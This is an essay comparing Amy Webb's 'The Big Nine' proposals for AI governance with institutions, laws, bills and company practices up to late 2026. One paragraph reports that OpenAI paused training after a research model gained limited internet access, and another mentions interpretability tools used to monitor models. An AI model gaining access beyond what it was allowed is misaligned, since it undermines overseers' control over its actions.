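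Countries with few resources probably also have more pressing needs than standards. At a panel in February 2026, summarised in Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026), Bella Wilkinson argued that universal agreement on AI governance was unachievable but that coalitions could agree on particular issues. She suggested that such countries might pool their computing power. Another speaker warned that unequal access to computing and good data would create a divide far larger than the earlier digital divide. A government short of computing power may care more about who will supply it than about who wrote the test for bias.

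### Two later proposals

The proposed Global AI Observatory (GAIO) has a similar acronym to GAIA but a more modest purpose. *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, models it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives governments scientific assessments and leaves policy to them. GAIO would keep a database of AI incidents and a register of the AI systems with the largest effects. It would also collect facts about AI spending and uses, run working groups on subjects such as jobs and health care, and publish an annual report with scenarios for the next two or three years.

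GAIO would go slightly beyond reporting, since Mulgan and colleagues also want it to draft model laws and ideally to set rules for outside access to models. But governments would make the decisions. If a company released an untested system, GAIO could record what went wrong but could not order a recall. To learn about the foreign laboratory, it would depend on disclosure or on whistleblowers, whom Mulgan and colleagues suggest encouraging. They see shared facts as a precondition for serious regulation. That order is reasonable, although Webb would presumably find it too slow.

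The other proposal keeps enforcement but drops most of the issues Webb covers. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* calls for the European Union to launch a body concerned only with catastrophe. States, companies, researchers and civil society would take part, and a rapid-response unit could meet within hours. The body's mandate would exclude privacy and bias because countries disagree about them too much. Bayer leaves out the disputed values to give China less to object to, whereas Webb hopes that China will accept GAIA's values in exchange for membership.

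Bayer also specifies a penalty. The organisation would license application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which many customers' software sends requests to powerful models on the developers' computers, and would revoke the licence of anyone who broke the rules. States could veto the basic standards but not their technical enforcement, so Washington could not use its veto to protect an American company. This answers the first test case much more definitely than Webb did. It is little help with the second because, as Bayer acknowledges, a laboratory can run a system privately. It also fails for models that people download and run themselves, including many Chinese ones.

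### What existing bodies do

As of December 2026, no international organisation has all of GAIA's powers, but several bodies do parts of its work. The work on standards is the furthest along. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish voluntary AI standards, which their national members agree by consensus. China helps write these standards, and it joined without other countries first having to exclude it.

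The Global Partnership on AI is closer to GAIA in its membership. Fifteen members, including the United States, Canada, Japan, India and the EU, founded it in 2020, a year after Webb's book. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, hosts it in Paris. According to EA Crux Project's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, the partnership includes more than 25 countries and the EU, has centres of expertise in Montreal and Paris, and prefers practical projects to binding rules.

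In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state. It appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 over American objections. The panel assesses evidence without prescribing policy, which is roughly the core of what Mulgan and colleagues wanted. It also addresses the complaint about the Global South better than GAIA does, but it has no power over anyone.

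In July 2025 China proposed its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, and promised to share AI with developing countries. China was inviting other countries to join a body it had proposed, whereas Webb had expected it to seek a place in one led by democracies. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the following summer's international meetings in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* and saw the two powers moving further apart.

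Some models are already tested before release, mostly at national level. The British and American government institutes have done this by agreement with the developers. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU formed a network of such institutes, which has run joint exercises to make their methods comparable. China was not among the founders, and the network can't block a release. China has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023, although the officials who run them focus largely on political content.

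Enforcement across borders exists mainly inside the EU. From August 2026, the European Commission can use the AI Act to fine developers of general-purpose models and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. These powers cover foreign companies that sell there, so the Commission could act against an American firm without the US government's consent, but not against a laboratory that sells nothing in Europe.

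The largest gap is still in monitoring the approach to AGI. Government institutes can study what developers agree to show them, and the UN panel can assess what researchers publish. No international inspector has the right to enter a data centre and see what a company or government is training there.

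## What Webb asked of the US government, companies and universities

GAIA would need many governments to agree, but Americans could carry out most of Webb's other recommendations on their own. She addressed them to the US government, the six American companies and universities, and she also gave ordinary readers some advice.

### Government: a plan, money and people who understand AI

Webb wanted a national AI strategy that would last longer than one presidency. The Obama administration published a comprehensive plan in 2016, too late for it to take hold, according to WIRED's *The Pentagon Needs to Woo AI Experts Away From Big Tech*. Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019, a few weeks before the book came out. That April, Webb told CXOTalk that the country still had no strategy and that nobody coordinated the agencies working on AI.

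The United States has since produced AI plans, but with little continuity between them. Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025 and published his own AI Action Plan that July.

Webb's most expensive demand was for federal funding of basic research, to relieve the pressure from investors. According to Principus' notes, Webb wrote that the six firms spent $63 billion on research and development in 2017, nearly five times the government's science and technology research budget. The notes say "million", which is surely a slip. But federal research and development spending that year was well over $100 billion, so the comparison holds only under a much narrower definition of public research.

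The Trump administration also thinks American science has a problem, but doesn't attribute it to a shortage of money. *Science A New Golden Age* (2026), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, says that scientific productivity slowed while research investment grew, and blames both dependence on a few old institutions and incentives that reward conformity. A year earlier the administration had asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, though Congress kept most of the money. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, urged the government to revitalise basic research alongside the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that uses AI to speed up science.

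Even a generous public research budget probably wouldn't free the companies from answering to their investors. The National Science Foundation receives roughly $9 billion a year, while the largest cloud companies were on track to borrow over $300 billion in bonds in 2026. Public grants would still be worth having, because they could pay university researchers to study safety without having to develop a product.

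Walsh (2019), in *Science Book Review*, doubted that governments would increase funding without increasing oversight. He is probably right, but that oversight might suit Webb, because an agency can write safety conditions into a grant and change them at the next renewal, which is much quicker than amending a law.

VentureBeat reported that Webb also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress expert studies of new technologies from the 1970s until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, critics had said its work was costly, slow and duplicated what other bodies did. At a hearing in the 2019–2020 Congress, a member of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee said that the committee's own experts were no replacement for the office, and that the committee had to sort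 through outside advice, much of it from people with a particular point of view.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, does some of this work, and Webb has been a fellow at its foresight centre. Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, has repeatedly introduced bills to restore the old office. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* counts 51 co-sponsors for one earlier bill, including the Republican Elise Stefanik, but only eleven, all Democrats, for the most recent one. A Democrat and a Republican introduced an identical bill in the Senate. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats supported a request for $6 million to restart the office, and at the end of that year Takano's staff still hoped to reintroduce the bill, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025).

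Webb's complaint that AI moves too fast for lawmakers applies to this office too, since a study that takes a year may describe models that nobody uses any more. But permanent staff could also answer lawmakers' questions the same day, which is perhaps a better reason to hire them than the studies are.

NYU Stern's *Professor Amy Webb's forthcoming book, "The Big Nine"* (2019) quotes her warning that "Washington is going to have a recruitment problem", because public service can't match the pay and benefits at technology companies. She told Fortune in April 2019 that the White House and Pentagon had "very little understanding" of AI. Google employees were protesting against the company's military contracts at the time, and Webb thought companies could reduce distrust by being more open about their government work.

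The companies are now much closer to the Pentagon, but not noticeably more open. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that Google's agreement to let the Defense Department use its AI for "all lawful uses" surprised the company's own AI researchers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) examined nine AI companies in the defence business, a different nine from Webb's. Between 2022 and 2024, these companies and their employees raised their campaign contributions to the members of Congress with power over the Pentagon by about 60 percent.

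The government still needs people who can judge the AI it buys. In March 2025 it closed 18F, an in-house team of technologists, but that December it announced the US Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms.

### Companies: slow down, explain, audit and share

*Amy Webb on the Future of AI* (Lew, 2019) summarises a talk in which Webb asked investors to give developers "more breathing room" and let them spend part of their research budgets on assessing risk. In the book, Webb goes further and wants AI "boxed in" until its benefits clearly outweigh the possible harms or someone finds a way to mitigate those harms. Taken literally, this would stop most research, because nobody knows the benefits of an experiment before running it.

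AI companies do sometimes pause their work. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. But OpenAI was reacting to an incident, whereas Webb wanted companies to work cautiously as a matter of course.

Webb wanted AI systems to be explainable because people can't challenge a decision they can't see. On CXOTalk, she gave the example of hiring software that rejects computer science graduates who also took courses in theology, comparative literature or music. The software treats the extra courses as anomalies, although Webb would see them as a reason to hire the person, and neither the applicant nor the employer learns what happened.

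Explanations of that kind remain hard to get from large models. Jack Lindsey, who works on the problem at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. His team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses such tools to help monitor its models, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

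Webb's most concrete proposal is for the companies to use AI to audit their training data. She told Rotman Insights Hub about a side project at IBM's research lab in India, which looked for gender bias in the fiction shortlisted for the Man Booker Prize between 1969 and 2017. An audit along those lines would go roughly like this:

1. Software picks out the people in a text and works out their gender.
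2. It links each person to the jobs, actions and descriptions that go with them.
3. Analysts compare the results for men and women. In IBM's analysis, male characters were more likely to have high-level jobs, while women were likely to appear as "teacher" or "whore".
4. The company publishes the problems.
5. The nine companies, or at least the six American ones, share the cost of new datasets.

IBM's project stopped after publishing its findings. The last step, correcting the data, is the hard one because somebody has to decide what a fair dataset would contain. If most nurses in a country are women, a corrected dataset could reflect that or show equal numbers, and there are reasonable arguments for both. It can also be unclear where a bias comes from. IBM's researchers used Goodreads descriptions of 275 shortlisted books, not the novels, so some of the stereotypes may come from the people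 who wrote the descriptions.

Shared datasets look less likely now than in 2019. Developers train language models on trillions of words, which they filter but can't rewrite, and most treat this data as a trade secret. Testing a system's decisions is often cheaper than auditing its data. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, so the test works even if nobody can explain the model.

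Webb also wanted each company to state in detail how it makes decisions about AI. She told CXOTalk that Google's ethics board, which the company dissolved about a week after launching it, had "no real teeth". Her book has 15 questions for companies to start from, including one, printed by Rotman, about the point at which people would accept AI evolving without humans directly in the loop. OpenAI and Anthropic now meet part of her demand by publishing long documents about how their models should behave, but they reveal much less about how executives decide what to build.

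The six companies have cooperated only partially. Google and Microsoft helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety research, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Webb also asked for systems that work together, and in 2025 several large developers adopted a common protocol for connecting AI models to outside tools. The protocol doesn't give people a data record they can take from one company to another, which was the part she cared about most.

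### Universities: ethics in every course, and a wider intake

Webb thinks universities train students in the technical skills a few companies want and neglect the rest. According to Walsh, she wants ethics in every technical course and more room for the humanities. Discussing Google's unconscious bias training with Rotman Insights Hub, she said a single programme can't solve the problem, just as a mandatory ethics class in an MBA doesn't stop unethical behaviour. People tend to treat isolated training as just a requirement to complete. Walsh would make room for the humanities by moving some technical training into the workplace, since tools change quickly and differ between companies.

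Universities have made some progress. Harvard was already adding ethics lessons taught by philosophers to its computer science courses when Webb wrote the book, and Stanford later did something similar. Under the professional societies' 2023 guidelines for computer science degrees, ethics is a required subject that should also be taught within the others.

Webb also asked universities to work with public and private organisations, to take risks with their curriculum, and to admit and give tenure to a wider range of people. She pointed out that only one woman and no people of colour attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually considered the founding event of AI. She counted political and religious differences as diversity too. Her request for diversity has become harder to meet because the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at most American universities in 2023 and the Trump administration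 has pressed universities to drop their diversity programmes.

ProSPER objected that Webb undermines her own case in the optimistic scenario when she suggests banning Chinese students to put pressure on Beijing. The ban would harm the students even if, as Webb might reply, it were a temporary way to influence their government and not a judgment of them. Many of the leading AI researchers at American institutions took their first degrees in China. Webb also worried that Beijing was luring American-trained Chinese researchers home, and a ban would make that much easier. The US government has also been inconsistent about Chinese students. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" their visas, and three months later Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 of them.

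### Can regulation keep up?

Webb's usual objection to regulation is that specific rules go out of date. According to Principus' notes, Webb adds in the book that any meaningful rules would be too restrictive to allow innovation. One law can have both faults. For example, a 2019 law about image-recognition software might have burdened hospitals for years and had no effect on chatbots.

ProSPER thought her position contradicted her comparison of AI to regulated public goods such as clean air. Webb told PBS that everyone has a stake in AI, "like the air", and should benefit from it and protect it. She would probably reply that calling AI a public good establishes whose interests count and who should help pay, but not which policy works best. She could add that AI changes from one year to the next, unlike lead in the air.

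That reply is reasonable, but clean-air law also shows a way to deal with the problem of speed. In the Clean Air Act, Congress set a goal of protecting public health and told the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality standards every five years, rather than writing every pollution limit into the law. An AI law could do the same with more frequent reviews. Several researchers want an expert agency of this kind. The Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' *Bibliography Imagining a New Digital Regulator* (2026) includes a proposal by Harold Feld and Lisa Macpherson for a commission that would oversee digital platforms and AI tools and do its own research. A regulator with its own researchers would depend less on companies to tell it what had changed.

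Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, is a more recent sceptic of regulation. He told 80,000 Hours that he worries about locking society into a poor arrangement, which differs from Webb's concern that rules will become irrelevant. Yet Ball, who had opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024, supported its successor in 2025 after new reasoning models impressed him. The later bill requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These requirements go out of date slowly because they don't depend on how a model works, so Webb's argument doesn't really apply to them.

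### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest the United States has come to Webb's collaborative approach. Companies signed the accord, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump on September 29, 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards are ready.

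Webb told CXOTalk she wanted companies to take part voluntarily, with economic incentives to keep them involved. The accord is voluntary, but its incentives are less obvious. The companies presumably want to stay on good terms with a large customer and avoid stricter laws, and both motives could fade. Its auditors will also work for the companies they examine, a familiar weakness of financial auditing. A separate voluntary White House scheme, described by Techdirt, lets developers submit models up to 30 days before release so that officials can test the models' cyber capabilities. It reportedly leaves out open models.

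Members of Congress have proposed something much closer to the regulation Webb opposed. Transformer described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. They differ in how far they go:

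- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

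Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which gives Webb's objection some force. If the length of task AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it would double five times by then, a 32-fold increase. But the draft gives officials powers they can use on whatever models exist at that point. It also tries to prevent the problem Webb describes in her optimistic scenario, where someone has to slow AI's self-improvement. A voluntary accord is a weak tool for that, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors.

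### What individuals can do

Webb told Rotman that people should check the privacy settings on their devices and accounts, read terms of service, and find out whether an app is using their photos to train AI. At work, they should ask whether they promote only people like themselves. She told CXOTalk that everyone should be able to explain in under five minutes what AI is and why it matters to their industry.

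These habits protect the person who follows them, but they do little about investors. ProSPER objected that Webb urges readers to stop demanding higher quarterly profits, when that pressure comes from large investors and hedge funds. The objection is fair, since most people who own shares hold them through funds that someone else manages. NYU Stern's *In an excerpt from her new book, "The Big Nine"* (2019) quotes her argument that the companies won't change "without a groundswell of support from us", but she leaves it rather unclear how that support would influence company boards.

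People have more influence as voters. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a pause on state AI laws from a budget bill. State legislators therefore remained free to act. In the November 2026 midterms, candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also judged that strong legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. If it passes, voters will have changed the companies' incentives through national regulation of the kind Webb advised against.
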